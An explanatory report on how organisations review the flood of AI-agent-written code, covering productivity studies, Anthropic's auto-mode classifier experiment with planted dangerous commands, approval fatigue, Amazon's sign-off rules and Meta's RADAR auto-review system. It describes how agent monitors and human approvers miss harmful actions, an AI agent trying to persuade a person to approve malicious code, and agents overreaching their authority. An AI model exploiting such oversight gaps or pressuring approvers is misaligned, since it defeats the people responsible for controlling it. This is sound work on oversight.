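# Human review of AI-generated code when there is too much of it to read

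## What code review does and how AI-written code outran it

In code review, a second person reads a proposed change to a program before it becomes part of the program. Most software companies and large open-source projects work this way. The practice descends from code inspection, in which engineers went through code together in formal meetings with a moderator and appointed reviewers. Today, reviewers write their comments on a website when they have time.

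This worked because writing code used to take longer than reading it, so a team could read all the code it wrote. AI agents can now write code faster than people can read it. An agent is a program built on a language model that takes a task in ordinary words, then edits files, runs commands and corrects its own mistakes until it has something to submit. One engineer can run several at once. Organisations now have to decide which edits a person must still read and which they can leave to AI reviewers and other automatic checks, and so far they disagree sharply. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (Newman, Bird and colleagues, 2026) describes a debate in which the software company StrongDM forbids human review of its code while the Debian project requires it for every submission.

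### From an edit to running software

Suppose an online shop wants to let customers combine two discount codes, and an engineer gives the job to an author agent, an AI agent that writes code for submission. The agent works on a copy of the shop's codebase (all of its source code), edits a few files, adds some tests and submits the result as a change, which is a proposed edit shown as lines removed and lines added. GitHub, the largest code-hosting site, calls this a pull request, and Meta calls it a diff.

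Automated checks usually run before a person reviews the change. A server builds the program with the change in it and runs automated tests, which are small programs that feed the code an input and compare the output with the right answer. For example, a test might check that a 100 euro basket comes to 85 euros after a 10 per cent discount code and then a 5 euro code. If the customer enters the codes in the other order, the total is 85.50 euros, and the tests will miss this unless somebody has written one for that order. Static analysis tools examine the text of the code without running it and look for known patterns of fault, such as a password left in the source. Neither kind of tool can determine whether the shop should let customers combine discounts at all.

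The author or software then picks one or more reviewers. Some files require approval from a code owner, the person or team responsible for them. Reviewers comment on particular lines, the author revises the change, and the reviewers accept or reject it. An AI reviewer, an agent that reads a change it did not write in the same session, can do some or all of this work. "Human review" here means that a person read the change and decided whether to accept it. Clicking "approve" without reading does not count, although the two look the same in most companies' statistics.

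After approval, someone merges the change into the shared codebase (engineers at Meta say they "land" it). The company builds a new release and puts it into production, often for a small share of customers at first, while engineers watch the error rate. If the discounts go wrong, the engineers roll back to the previous version. This ends the fault within minutes, but the shop has lost some money on orders placed before the rollback.

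A rollback restores the old code but does not reverse the faulty code's other effects, such as leaked customer records or a copied secret. The most important distinction for deciding who should read what is therefore between routine and critical code. Code is routine if later checks can catch its faults or a rollback can undo them, as with the discount feature. Code is critical if its failure would defeat the other checks or be impossible to undo. The clearest examples of critical code are programs that sign software and programs that verify those signatures.

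### Signatures and keys

A digital signature lets a computer check where a file came from and whether anyone has altered it since it was signed. The signer holds two mathematically linked numbers, a signing key that stays secret and a public key that anyone may have. To sign a release, the signer's software computes a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if even one character of the file does, and combines it with the signing key to produce the signature. A customer's computer recomputes the hash and uses the public key to test whether the signature matches. Only someone with the signing key could have made a matching signature. The test doesn't measure the quality of the code, so a release containing a back door still passes if it was signed with the right key.

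The customer's computer also has to verify that the public key belongs to the vendor. It does this with a certificate, a statement of the key's ownership signed with a second key. A third key can certify the second, and the chain ends at a root key, whose public half came with the operating system, browser or device. A thief with the secret half of a root key could certify his own keys, and every machine that trusts the root would accept them. To replace the root, its owner would have to update all those machines. Organisations therefore use root keys rarely, and they keep valuable keys in a hardware security module (HSM), a tamper-resistant device that generates the key internally and signs the hashes it receives without revealing the key. An HSM stops a thief from copying the key, but an intruder who has gained the right to send it requests can still use it to sign a malicious file.

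A fault in signature checking is a different kind of problem from a fault in the discounts, because the fix would normally reach customers as a software update, and the update system relies on the check that has failed.

### What a reader is for

In a 2013 study at Microsoft, Alberto Bacchelli and Christian Bird observed, interviewed and surveyed developers and managers, and sorted hundreds of code review comments by subject. People said they reviewed code mainly to find defects, but the comments were less about defects than they expected. Much of the benefit came from colleagues learning from each other, keeping up with the team's work and finding better ways to solve the problem. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) also describes review as both a quality gate and a way for a project to pass on knowledge, and adds that review settles who answers for a contribution.

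An AI reviewer could in principle fulfil the first purpose completely without serving the other two. If an agent reads the discount change and finds the rounding fault, the shop avoids the fault, but no second engineer has learned how discounts work or taken responsibility for the decision. Some of that loss is already visible in the survey by Newman and colleagues, where 62 per cent of respondents agreed that their exchanges with authors feel less like mentoring than before AI-assisted authoring, and 19 per cent disagreed. Opinion on whether review has become less useful for keeping up with the codebase split 43 to 38, too close to call. One engineer called review "my main mechanism for understanding what's happening in the product", so he hesitated to let his review agent run unattended.

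### How much a team can read

A team's daily reading capacity is the number of engineers times the lines each reads in an hour times the hours each spends reading. Ten engineers who each read 300 lines an hour for one hour a day can read 3,000 lines. If their agents write 20,000 lines a day, the team can read 15 per cent of the code.

The reading rate is a rule of thumb from before AI coding tools. SmartBear, which makes review software, studied reviews at Cisco in the mid-2000s and advised staying below roughly 300 to 500 lines an hour, so 300 is at the cautious end. The assumption of an hour of review a day is easier to defend. Developers surveyed for *Quo Vadis, Code Review?* (2025) reported a median of about three hours a week. Newman and colleagues surveyed people with recent review comments and found a median of six to ten hours. At three hours a week, the ten engineers would read 9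 per cent of the agents' output, and at ten hours, 30 per cent. Reading all of it would take each engineer about six hours and forty minutes every working day.

AI-written summaries may speed up review, but a person who has read the summary has not read the code. Without more hours or fewer lines, a team that requires human approval for every change can either read at the careful rate and let the queue grow, or skim. To get through all 20,000 lines in their daily hour, the ten engineers would have to read 2,000 each, nearly seven times the careful rate. Researchers have found companies doing both.

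### Longer queues or thinner reading

The largest study suggests that the review queue is a bottleneck. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) used records from Jellyfish, a company whose product tracks engineering teams' code changes, tasks and calendars, as well as which AI tools each firm adopted and when. Because firms adopted the tools at different times, the two Harvard economists could compare changes at a firm after adoption with changes over the same months at firms that had not adopted them. In their August version, which covered 718 firms, adopting AI agents raised the number of lines added by 30 per cent and the number of pull requests by 23 per cent. The number of finished tasks did not rise by a statistically significant amount, and the estimates ruled out a rise of more than 12 per cent.

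Chen and Stratton's November version follows 720,542 engineers at 655 firms up to August 2026 and finds larger effects. Woodruff (2026) discusses the results in *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News*. After firms adopted agents, lines of code rose by 44 per cent and pull requests by 35.7 per cent. Finished tasks rose by 13.7 per cent, which Chen and Stratton call borderline and which is just above the upper limit they gave in August. The time from submission to approval grew by 56.1 per cent. For each change, active review took 58.5 per cent longer and reviewers left 38.6 per cent more comments. Chen and Stratton estimate that firms shifted labour accordingly, with coding labour down 22.7 per cent and review labour up 43.4 per cent. Bug reports per developer did not change significantly.

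So review labour grew about as fast as the code did, but the queue still got longer. Part of the reason may be that the code was worse when it reached reviewers, since a larger share of changes in the August data needed revision. Another part is that a firm cannot easily add reviewers. People who already knew the code did 82.8 per cent of the reviews, and that knowledge takes time to build.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) uses data on 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests at one mid-sized maker of business software. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer told engineers to double the number of merged pull requests per head within a year. The company got close to that target in the tenth month, by which time it labelled about 90 per cent of pull requests as AI-authored. Each reviewer's load had doubled, automated review covered more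 changes than human review did, and the remaining human reviews were increasingly approvals without comment. After reading the paper, Woodruff withdrew his claim from earlier the same week that most teams respond to the volume of code by rubber-stamping it. He may have conceded a little too much, given the rise in approvals without comment.

In *Scaling Code Reviews*, Salesforce engineers Appajodu and Boyapati report that the company's code volume rose by about 30 per cent and that pull requests regularly passed 20 files and 1,000 lines. At 300 lines an hour, 1,000 lines take more than three hours to read. Yet the time reviewers spent on the largest pull requests levelled off or fell, and Appajodu and Boyapati concluded that reviewers had stopped engaging with them. They give no figures for the fall, and they were introducing an internal review tool meant to address the problem.

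These accounts can be consistent with Chen and Stratton's estimates, which are averages over hundreds of firms and could include a few where review collapsed. Incentives probably matter too. The company that He and colleagues studied counted merged pull requests, and a reviewer who sends a change back lowers that number, at least for that week. Woodruff points out that firms that pay for an analytics product may also be more careful than most. Some of the decline in review thoroughness may have little to do with agents. Awan (2026), in *Does Working with AI Agents Change How Developers Code, Test, and Review?*, compared 669 developers before and after agents arrived in their repositories and found that reviews became faster, less detailed and more permissive, but the same happened among 228 developers in repositories without agent activity.

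Nobody has shown a clear rise in faults. Bug reports stayed level in Chen and Stratton's sample, where people read more carefully. At the company in He and colleagues' study, people read less, yet the share of changes that engineers later reversed and the number of fixes after merging also stayed level. The second result is more awkward for defenders of human review, because it suggests that reading was not what kept faults out of much routine code. The evidence is weak, though, because neither reversals nor bug reports would reveal a security hole that no one has found yet, and Chen and Stratton had no data on outages.

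The pressure to cope with the volume of code by reading less of it will grow. In Chen and Stratton's simulation, software output rises by 57.8 per cent by 2031 if review keeps its present pace, and by 341.4 per cent if review speeds up as fast as coding. Woodruff worries that a manager who looks only at time to approval cannot tell a team that has learned to review faster from one that has stopped reviewing.

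### Who looks at the agents' changes

In *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026) examined 33,596 pull requests by AI agents in GitHub projects with at least 100 stars (bookmarks that are a rough sign of popularity). Of these, 61 per cent had no recorded review. AI agents alone had reviewed about 23 per cent, and a person had visibly taken part in reviewing the remaining 16 per cent.

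Whether a person looks at a change seems to depend more on the project than on whether an agent or a human wrote the code. In the repositories where Duma and colleagues had pull requests from both, a person took part in 30.1 per cent of the agents' pull requests and 30.8 per cent of the humans'. Agents' changes went without any review slightly less often than people's did. In the other repositories, by subtraction, about 74 per cent of agents' changes had no recorded review. The researchers did not adjust for the size or difficulty of the changes.

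People commented differently on agents' changes than on other people's. Duma and colleagues sorted the human comments using text patterns, which agreed with their own reading in 96.5 per cent of 800 cases. On agents' changes, 26 per cent of human comments were instructions to an AI agent, for instance to fix a failing test, compared with fewer than 2 per cent on people's changes. Such a comment shows that someone was steering the agent, but not that they had judged the code. Even the comments that the researchers classed as human review include bare remarks such as "lgtm" (looks good to me). The records measure conversation, and reading only indirectly, so a maintainer who reads every line and merges without commenting is counted as having done no review.

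Asking developers directly has its own problems, but it does provide evidence about how they read code. Newman and colleagues interviewed 24 developers, most of them chosen for their heavy review load, and then surveyed 2,590 in July and August 2026. Three of the four authors work at Microsoft, and they identify the company under study only as a large multinational. About 9 per cent of those contacted gave usable answers. Of those who could compare, 56 per cent said that keeping up with the volume of review had become harder since AI-assisted authoring, and 22 per cent said it had become easier. Sixty per cent said they met oversized changes more often than before, and 13 per cent said less often. Thirty-five per cent said that at least half the time they had reviewed less thoroughly than they wanted to.

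Several interviewees traced the burden to authors who submit code they have not read. Reviewers used to decide how carefully to read a change by who wrote it, and skimmed the work of colleagues whose code was usually sound. A colleague's record is a poor guide when an agent has written the change, and one engineer said he now had to treat every submission as an intern's. In the survey, 49 per cent of respondents said they met authors who could not explain their own change more often than before, while 26 per cent said they met them less often. Seventy-one per cent said their reviewing had moved towards higher-level matters such as design and intent. Some welcomed this because AI had removed the small faults, while others no longer had time to read line by line.

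A smaller survey by LeadDev, a media company for engineering managers, shows how loosely the word "review" is now used. Its sponsor, CodeRabbit, sells an AI code reviewer and so had an interest in finding that human review is short of capacity. Kerner (2026), in *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code*, reports the answers of 377 engineers and engineering leaders in the United States and Europe. Forty-five per cent named review capacity as the biggest bottleneck in delivering software. Eighty-two per cent said that developers still manually review most or all AI-generated code before merging it. Yet 58 per cent said they understand the intent of the code but not every detail, and another 11 per cent said they mostly check whether it runs and passes its tests. Much of the review reported by the 82 per cent would therefore not count as human review if the term requires reading the code.

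The same respondents disagreed about who is accountable when one agent writes a change, another reviews it and an automated system merges it. Forty-eight per cent would hold the person who asked for the change accountable, and 14 per cent the person who approved it.

### AI reviewers have not cleared the backlog

To reduce the amount people must read, organisations can have AI review code too, and many already do. In the LeadDev survey, 47 per cent of respondents said that their organisations rely on coding agents to review the code those same agents wrote. In Chen and Stratton's November data, 79.1 per cent of firms had adopted AI review tools, but people still did most of the reviewing at those firms, and the queue still grew.

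Newman and colleagues compared four measures of how much developers used AI for review, or encountered its comments, with how hard the developers found it to keep up. None of the measures was associated with less difficulty. Developers who had used AI for review reported slightly more difficulty, which Newman and colleagues attribute to overloaded people turning to the tool. That explanation is plausible, so the survey cannot show that AI review fails to help, since the same developers might have been worse off without it. Of these developers, 78 per cent said AI had improved the quality of their reviewing and 68 per cent said it had made them faster.

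Reviewers can spend less time on each change and still fall behind if the number of changes grows. They also have to read the AI reviewer's comments. In the LeadDev survey, 74 per cent of respondents said a person always or usually verifies what the AI reviewer flags. Of the developers who answered Newman and colleagues on this point, 53 per cent found its comments too long or complex at least half the time, and 54 per cent said it missed important issues at least that often. AI review saves a team less reading if people must check its comments and also look for issues it may have missed.

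The developers in that study had more confidence in sending less to the reviewer. Among the measures that did not depend on AI review tools, the two they most often chose as helpful were expecting authors to review their own changes before asking a colleague to, and a better explanation of what the author meant to do. Thirty-six per cent also said they now judge the risk of a change to decide how closely to read it. That requires knowing where the risk lies, but 68 per cent of LeadDev's respondents said that reviewers do not consistently know which changes need deeper scrutiny.

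## How people perform as approvers: a test with 1,053 participants

A reviewer's catch rate is the share of faulty changes or dangerous actions that the reviewer stops. Surveys and repository records show how much people read, or say they read, but they cannot be used to calculate a catch rate because nobody knows how many harmful things reviewers missed. An experimenter can measure it by planting a faulty change or dangerous action and recording what the reviewer does. In August 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published a catch rate for people supervising a coding agent.

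The figures come from Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), an announcement about the company's own agent. Claude Code can show the user a command it is about to run and ask for permission, which the user grants or refuses. In auto mode, a classifier, an AI system that sorts actions into acceptable and unacceptable ones, decides instead of the user. Anthropic designed it to block actions that are irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's environment. After a block, the agent usually finds a safer route or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking for permission.

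### The planted command

A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers for a coding study. They worked with the agent in a test environment and answered its permission prompts. Partway through each session, the text of one prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Nothing dangerous ran, whether or not the tester approved. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not which behaviour the study measured.

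The testers refused the dangerous command 143 times out of 1,053, or 13.6 per cent. The classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89 per cent. The testers caught about 17 per cent early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts. The classifier's rate did not change with session length.

This decline is usually called approval fatigue. People who answer one request after another, nearly all of them harmless, pay less attention to each. Many users eventually get rid of the requests. According to Anthropic, 62 per cent of Claude Code users have at some point switched off permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions start with the checks off.

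Fatigue explains only part of the result, though. Testers approved about five in six dangerous commands even early in a session, before they had time to tire. They may have trusted the agent not to propose anything harmful, failed to understand the command, or never read it. Some of the later decline may reflect which testers got that far, since those who click without reading reach the fiftieth prompt sooner.

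### What the person adds to the classifier

Anthropic also reported that the classifier alone caught the command 800 times and the person alone caught it 6 times. The person caught it 143 times in total, so both caught it 137 times and neither caught it in the remaining 110 of the 1,053 cases.

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
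| Person approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

If a command could run only when both the classifier and a person had allowed it, they would have stopped 943 commands, or 89.6 per cent, compared with 89.0 per cent for the classifier alone. Having a person answer every prompt would have added 0.6 of a percentage point.

The usual argument for a second check relies on multiplying the miss rates. People missed 86.4 per cent and the classifier missed 11.0 per cent, so 9.5 per cent should get past both. This holds only if the two are independent, meaning that a miss by one does not make a miss by the other more likely. If they were, people would have refused 13.6 per cent of the 116 commands that the classifier allowed, or about 16. They refused 6 (5.2 per cent), so 10.4 per cent of all the commands got past both.

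If each session counts as a separate trial, chance alone would produce so few extra catches less than 1% of the time. Some commands probably look harmless to both people and classifiers. But the evidence is weaker than the number of sessions suggests, because Anthropic does not say how many different commands it used, and the classifier may have missed the same few repeatedly. This overlap in what they missed made little difference here because the testers had so little to add. It would matter far more with two good reviewers, so it is a concern when one AI system reviews another's code.

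### How far the result reaches

Anthropic sells Claude Code and published the experiment to justify making auto mode the default, so it had an interest in the outcome. The most important omission is the classifier's rate of false alarms, because a classifier that blocked every command would score 100 per cent and be useless. Gusto, a customer quoted in the announcement, saw at least one block in about 10 per cent of its sessions. The classifier therefore plainly lets most work through, but that figure does not separate justified blocks from mistaken ones.

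The classifier also misses some deliberate attacks. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding work, and the classifier missed 12 per cent of them. The miss rate fell to 7 per cent after Anthropic strengthened the classifier. Anthropic still advises people to review Claude's actions themselves for high-stakes changes to production infrastructure. That advice makes sense only if people review more carefully when they know the stakes are high, which the experiment did not test.

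The participants had little at stake. They were working on a made-up project, so a bad command could not have harmed their own files or their employer's customer data. But they knew they were being evaluated, which should have made them more careful than usual.

Anthropic also has some evidence from real work. It had a model grade the harm in sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Of these, 6.3 per cent of sessions with manual approval contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for, against 2.4 per cent in auto mode. This is consistent with the test results, but people who choose manual approval may be doing different and riskier work, and flagged sessions are not typical.

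People have done much better in other tests. In an experiment by Yan (2026), *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, 34 people each approved or refused 18 agent actions, one by one, over a simulated day. Seven of the 18 actions overstepped the agent's authority. Participants approved 96 of the 238 overreaching actions and stopped the rest, about 60 per cent. A person who caught 60 per cent of what Anthropic's classifier missed would have raised the combined catch rate to about 95.5 per cent.

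A browser game gave a similar figure. scalex.dev's *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands* analyses 409,000 decisions by players who approved or denied an agent's commands against the clock. The average player caught about two in three threats. Players also blocked many harmless commands. For example, 45 per cent refused one that only clears out old build files, a routine step before a new build. Just over a third of players caught every threat, but only 20.8 per cent did so while blocking no more than one in five safe commands.

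Much of the gap is probably due to how often dangerous commands appeared. About a third of the commands in the game were threats, and the players knew to look for them. Anthropic's testers encountered one dangerous command in a whole session, without warning. Everyday work with an agent is closer to what the testers experienced, but with even fewer threats.

### Older research on attention

These results are consistent with earlier research in psychology. In the 1940s Norman Mackworth, who was studying why radar operators missed signals, had volunteers watch a pointer move round a dial and report its occasional double jumps. They missed more after the first half hour. In 2005 Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues had people search cluttered images, much as airport staff search luggage scans. They missed 7 per cent of targets when half the images contained one, and 30 per cent when one image in a hundred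 did.

A related failing is automation bias, in which people rely on an automated system instead of their own judgement. In a 1999 experiment with a simulated flight task, Linda Skitka and colleagues found that people with a reliable but imperfect computer aid missed events that people without the aid noticed. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reviews earlier studies of software prompts, in which phone users paid little attention to the permissions that apps requested, and computer users noticed security warnings less after seeing them repeatedly.

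These experiments concern pointers, images and warning boxes, so they do not give a catch rate for code. But they make it less likely that Anthropic's result is due only to careless testers or a badly designed prompt. They also suggest that telling people to concentrate will not help for long.

### Commands, plans and code

Approving a command is a different task from reviewing a change. The user sees one line in the middle of other work and decides in seconds, often without the context that would show what the line does. The threat that players missed most often in the browser game was `npm run analyze`, a shortcut that runs whatever script the project has stored under that name. The log just above the prompt showed that this script would send data to an outside server, but 64.7 per cent of players still approved the command. Someone reviewing a change can read the edited text, compare it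 with the rest of the program, and return to it later.

People who review code carefully do not necessarily review an agent's actions carefully. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of the 105 who said they carefully reviewed most or all of the generated code, 61 per cent often approved at least one kind of agent action without close review. Among the other developers the figure was 67 per cent, a difference that could easily be chance. The 13.6 per cent is therefore a poor estimate of the share of faults a code reviewer would catch, and it could be too high or too low.

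Knowing about the danger did not seem to help either. Of the developers who had heard of security or privacy problems with agents, 70 per cent approved actions without close review, against 43 per cent of those who had not. Wu and colleagues suggest that heavy users both hear of more incidents and approve more actions, but the gap remained after they adjusted for how often and for how long people had used agents.

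More encouragingly, the same Anthropic announcement reports that users reject 39 per cent of Claude Code's plans but only 3 per cent of its single permission prompts. A plan outlines the work Claude Code will do if the user approves. Plans come up less often than permission prompts and cover more work, so the difference suggests that people examine rare, substantial decisions more closely.

The comparison needs some care because a rejection does not always mean that the user caught a problem. Most single commands are harmless and deserve approval, while a user may reject a safe plan because she wants a different design. But people who approved plans out of habit would not reject 39 per cent of them, so users must be looking at the plans.

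The developers in Wu and colleagues' survey most often stepped in because an agent had misunderstood the task (65 per cent), chosen a wrong or overcomplicated approach (54 per cent) or changed more than they had asked for (51 per cent). Only 34 per cent named a risky or destructive command. Developers can see the first two problems in a plan, before the agent has written any code, and the third in the list of edited lines. Those who inspected the edited lines were also less likely to approve several of the riskier actions, such as reading secrets or changing production settings.

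People can also resist pressure. In one of the UK AI Security Institute's 2026 tests, an AI agent tried and failed to persuade a person to approve malicious code, according to the institute's *Incident Report*.

A filter could settle the small questions and leave people the few that matter, which is roughly how auto mode works. It is uncertain whether people then pay more attention to the questions that reach them. In Yan's second group, an automated reviewer screened the agent's actions, but people still approved 46.1 per cent of the overreaching actions that came to them for a decision.

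### Amazon's reported sign-off rule

In March 2026 Amazon's shopping site had four serious failures in a week, one of which kept customers from checking out or seeing prices for about six hours. *‘Proceed with caution’* (Rogelberg, 2026) relays a Financial Times report of an internal email from Dave Treadwell, the senior vice president responsible for the site's technology. According to that report, junior and mid-level engineers would now need a more senior engineer to sign off their AI-assisted changes. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) adds that a briefing document for the weekly operations meeting first listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a run of incidents, but that someone deleted the line before the meeting.

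Amazon rejected most of this. It said that only one of the incidents involved AI tools and that none involved AI-written code. In that one incident, it said, an engineer followed bad advice that an AI tool had taken from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon also said that the report of new approval requirements for engineers working with AI was false.

It is therefore disputed whether the rule existed. There is better evidence for a narrower measure. Roytburg cites CNBC's report of a document in which Treadwell promised "controlled friction" for changes to the most critical parts of the shop, and NDTV, drawing on Business Insider, reports that the measure covered roughly 335 systems. After an earlier, smaller interruption at its cloud division, Amazon announced "mandatory peer review for production access". So the company does turn to human approval after failures, though it is unclear what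 it required in March.

Anthropic's experiment suggests that the success of a senior sign-off rule would depend on how many changes arrive. It does not show that the rule would fail, because a senior engineer reading a colleague's change has knowledge that the testers lacked, and the task is closer to judging a plan than to answering a prompt. If two of the ten engineers in the earlier example are senior, the other eight submit 16,000 of the 20,000 lines that the team's agents write each day. If each senior engineer reads for an hour a day at the careful rate of 300 lines an hour, together they cover less than 4 per cent of those 16,000 lines. Reading for eight hours a day and doing nothing else, they would cover 30 per cent.

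In TechTarget's *The human in the loop is falling asleep*, Tony Garcia, who runs security and engineering at the financial technology company Infineo, says his AI system can produce dozens of pull requests in a day that need human approval. Eventually, he says, a person "just rubber-stamps a bunch of PRs to get them done". He is building agents to pick out what a person should look at, and wants human approval for anything a company cannot undo.

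The reported rule would have applied to changes made with AI, which means nearly all changes at a company where most engineers use it. The extra checks on 335 critical systems are based on how much harm a fault could do, so senior engineers have fewer changes to read and a better reason to read them. Neither measure would necessarily have prevented the one incident in which Amazon admits AI played a role, because the engineer had acted on bad advice and the fault was not in AI-written code.

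In June 2026 Eric Brandwine, a vice president at Amazon Security, said that people who repeatedly approve agents' actions do a good job at first, then an acceptable one, and "pretty quickly they'll be doing a poor job" (The Next Web, *Amazon says human-in-the-loop AI oversight is failing*). He prefers to limit what each agent can do and to record on whose behalf it acts, so that whoever deployed the agent answers for an outage even if nobody approved the individual step.

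A senior engineer who signs off on a change is answerable for it, whether or not they read it. That can be a reason to keep the rule, but it is unfair to an engineer who must approve more than anyone could read. IBM calls such arrangements "liability laundering" in a statement quoted by The Next Web. A company that wants sign-off to do more than assign responsibility could use Anthropic's method of planting known faults in a few changes, keeping those changes out of production, and counting how many of them the senior engineers send back.

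## Meta: merging low-risk changes without a human reviewer

In 2022, Meta's code review team wrote on the company's engineering blog that "every diff must be reviewed, without exception" (Meta, 2022). The company now merges thousands of changes a day without waiting for a person to read them. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) describes RADAR (Risk Aware Diff Auto Review), the system that selects these changes. Amazon's extra checks on 335 systems were meant to find where a fault would do the most harm, whereas Meta looked for changes that could do hardly any.

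### Three times as much code

Over one year, the average size of a change merged by a person at Meta rose by 105.9 per cent, and the number of changes per developer per month rose by 51 per cent. Adams and colleagues attribute more than 80 per cent of the rise in the number of changes to AI agents. Multiplying the two figures gives a rough estimate that each developer produced 3.1 times as many lines as a year before (2.059 × 1.51). It is rough because the size figure covers only changes that people merged. Meanwhile, the share of changes reviewed within 24 hours fell, and some large groups had thousands of changes waiting.

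Meta's product output did not triple along with its code. In January 2026 its finance chief, Susan Li, said output per engineer had risen 30 per cent since the start of 2025, according to Axios' *Zuck's vision for an AI-powered workforce* (2026). The Next Web's *Meta planned to cut some teams by 60% and replace the work* cites a June internal post in which the chief technology officer, Andrew Bosworth, reported that changes to internal platforms and infrastructure had risen 220 per cent in a year, while changes that reached users as new or improved features had risen 36 per cent. The measures differ, but they suggest that much of the extra code was upkeep.

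Some of that upkeep comes from RACER, an agent that finds its own work. *Autonomous Refactoring for Perfective Maintenance at Scale* (Mockus, Banga and colleagues, 2026) describes how it searches Meta's code for unused functions, overcomplicated ones and outdated calls, then edits the code, tests the result and submits a change. Each kind of job has a runbook, a prepared prompt with instructions and limits. There were more than 500 runbooks at the time of the study. People still had to approve everything RACER wrote, which created what the paper calls a "wall of diffs". Meta considered giving reviewers credit for working through it.

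### Scoring a change before anyone reads it

Meta originally built the risk score at the centre of RADAR to manage code freezes. Like many companies, it used to freeze its code around busy periods such as Black Friday, when few engineers were on duty and an outage would affect the most users. At first, release engineers decided which changes could still go in. Later, Meta froze the parts of the codebase that experts had listed as risky. This was crude because it held up even changes that only corrected a comment in a listed file.

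In *Moving Faster and Reducing Risk* (2024), Abreu, Murali and colleagues replaced the list with a prediction of how likely each change was to cause a serious incident. The first version used logistic regression, a standard statistical formula, to calculate this probability from about a dozen measurements. These included how many files the change touched, whether those files had been involved in an earlier incident or belonged to a critical service, and how many changes the author had merged before.

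The second version was a language model that read the change, its title and the author's test plan. The researchers trained it on past changes labelled 1 if they had caused an incident and 0 if they had not. The risk score is the probability that the model gives to the label 1. They ranked 181,052 changes from the summer of 2023 by this score, of which 305 (0.17 per cent) had caused incidents. The riskiest tenth contained 42.3 per cent of the incident-causing changes, and the riskiest half contained 88.5 per cent. Without the training on past incidents, the same model did worse than the regression.

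Meta (2025) reports that during one event in 2024 the score let engineers merge more than 10,000 changes that a freeze would have stopped. By 2025 Meta had counted 19 uses for the score. Amazon's Prime Video also has blanket freezes for live broadcasts, and *Deployment Risk Assessment Using Diff-Aware Features* (2026) tests whether measurements of the edited code alone can replace them.

RADAR uses the score as a percentile. A threshold of 5 lets through only the safest 5 per cent of changes, and a threshold of 50 lets through the safer half.

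Meta trained the score on data from a period when a person had to review every change, so the 305 incidents in the test were the ones that human reviewers had failed to prevent. When a reviewer caught a fault, no incident followed, and the model learned to treat the change as harmless. A low score therefore predicts that a change is unlikely to cause an incident *if somebody reviews it*. Only experience with unreviewed changes can show whether the same is true without review.

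A risk score learned from past incidents is also least reliable for critical code that rarely fails. Code that verifies signatures may run for ten years without an incident and then fail catastrophically. Its clean history would lower its risk score, though a label marking it as part of a critical service might raise the score again. This is a good reason to keep some hand-written exclusions, even crude ones, as RADAR does.

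### Two changes on their way through

Suppose RACER submits a change that deletes a function no other code seems to call. An engineer also has her agent write a change that keeps users logged in after they reset their password.

RADAR first sorts changes by author and source. The deletion comes from a bot and the login change counts as human-authored, since the engineer submits it under her own name, even if an agent wrote every line. The label therefore records who is responsible for the change more reliably than who wrote it. The source decides how strict the later checks are:

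| Source | Safest share admitted by the score | Does the AI reviewer read each change? | What Meta vets beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Script that makes a fixed edit | Score not used | No | The script |
| Script that uses a language model | 20 per cent | Yes | The script's configuration |
| RACER runbook | 20 per cent, or 50 if on a trusted list | Yes | The runbook's 60-day record |
| Engineer | 5 per cent | Yes | The author's role and experience |

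Each part of the company can override these defaults. One set the threshold for bots so loosely that the score effectively blocked no changes, which left the decision to the AI reviewer.

RADAR next excludes open-source code, code that already requires additional reviews, and code covered by the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, the American law on financial reporting. Under that law, auditors may expect a second person to have approved each change. For engineers' changes, RADAR also has lists of forbidden files and phrases. If the login team has put its files on such a list, the password change goes straight to a colleague for review. The author must generally also be on a team that is on call for problems and either have an engineering job or have made more than ten changes in the past year.

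The deletion has to pass a check on its runbook. Over the previous 60 days, the runbook must have merged some minimum number of changes, had few changes reverted or rejected by people, and caused no incidents. Meta permanently blocks certain runbooks that have caused incidents or that target sensitive areas. Two runbooks that make identical edits can therefore be treated differently if one has a worse history. A daily cap of between 10 and 2,000 changes per runbook limits how far a faulty runbook can spread a mistake before someone notices, though at the upper end the mistake could still spread quite far.

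Both changes then get a risk score. A small deletion in a file with little activity would probably fall in the safer half. The login change touches a critical service, perhaps in a file with past incidents, so it is unlikely to be among the safest 5 per cent.

The AI reviewer reads the edited lines and classifies each edit as safe or risky. Safe edits include removing dead code, reformatting, adding tests or log messages, and restructuring code without changing its behaviour. Risk signals include large structural edits, logic errors, slow code and security holes, such as a way to bypass a login check. RADAR accepts a change only if every edit falls into a safe category and the AI reviewer rates its own confidence at 8 out of 10 or higher. Any risk signal sends the change to a person. Adams and colleagues don't report how often a change rated 8 turns out to be faulty.

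Merging without a reviewer also requires sound automated tests. Their quality depends on who wrote them, and they can miss a harmful deletion if another program looks up the deleted function by name while running, which a search of the code would not reveal. Meta has been working on this weakness separately. *Catching Bugs Before They Land* (Thummala, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) describes tests that a language model writes to make a particular change fail. One version works out what the change's author intended and tests the most likely points of failure. The other assumes that the change is faulty and looks for any difference in behaviour. Several models then judge whether each failure is a real bug, and engineers still look at some of the doubtful cases.

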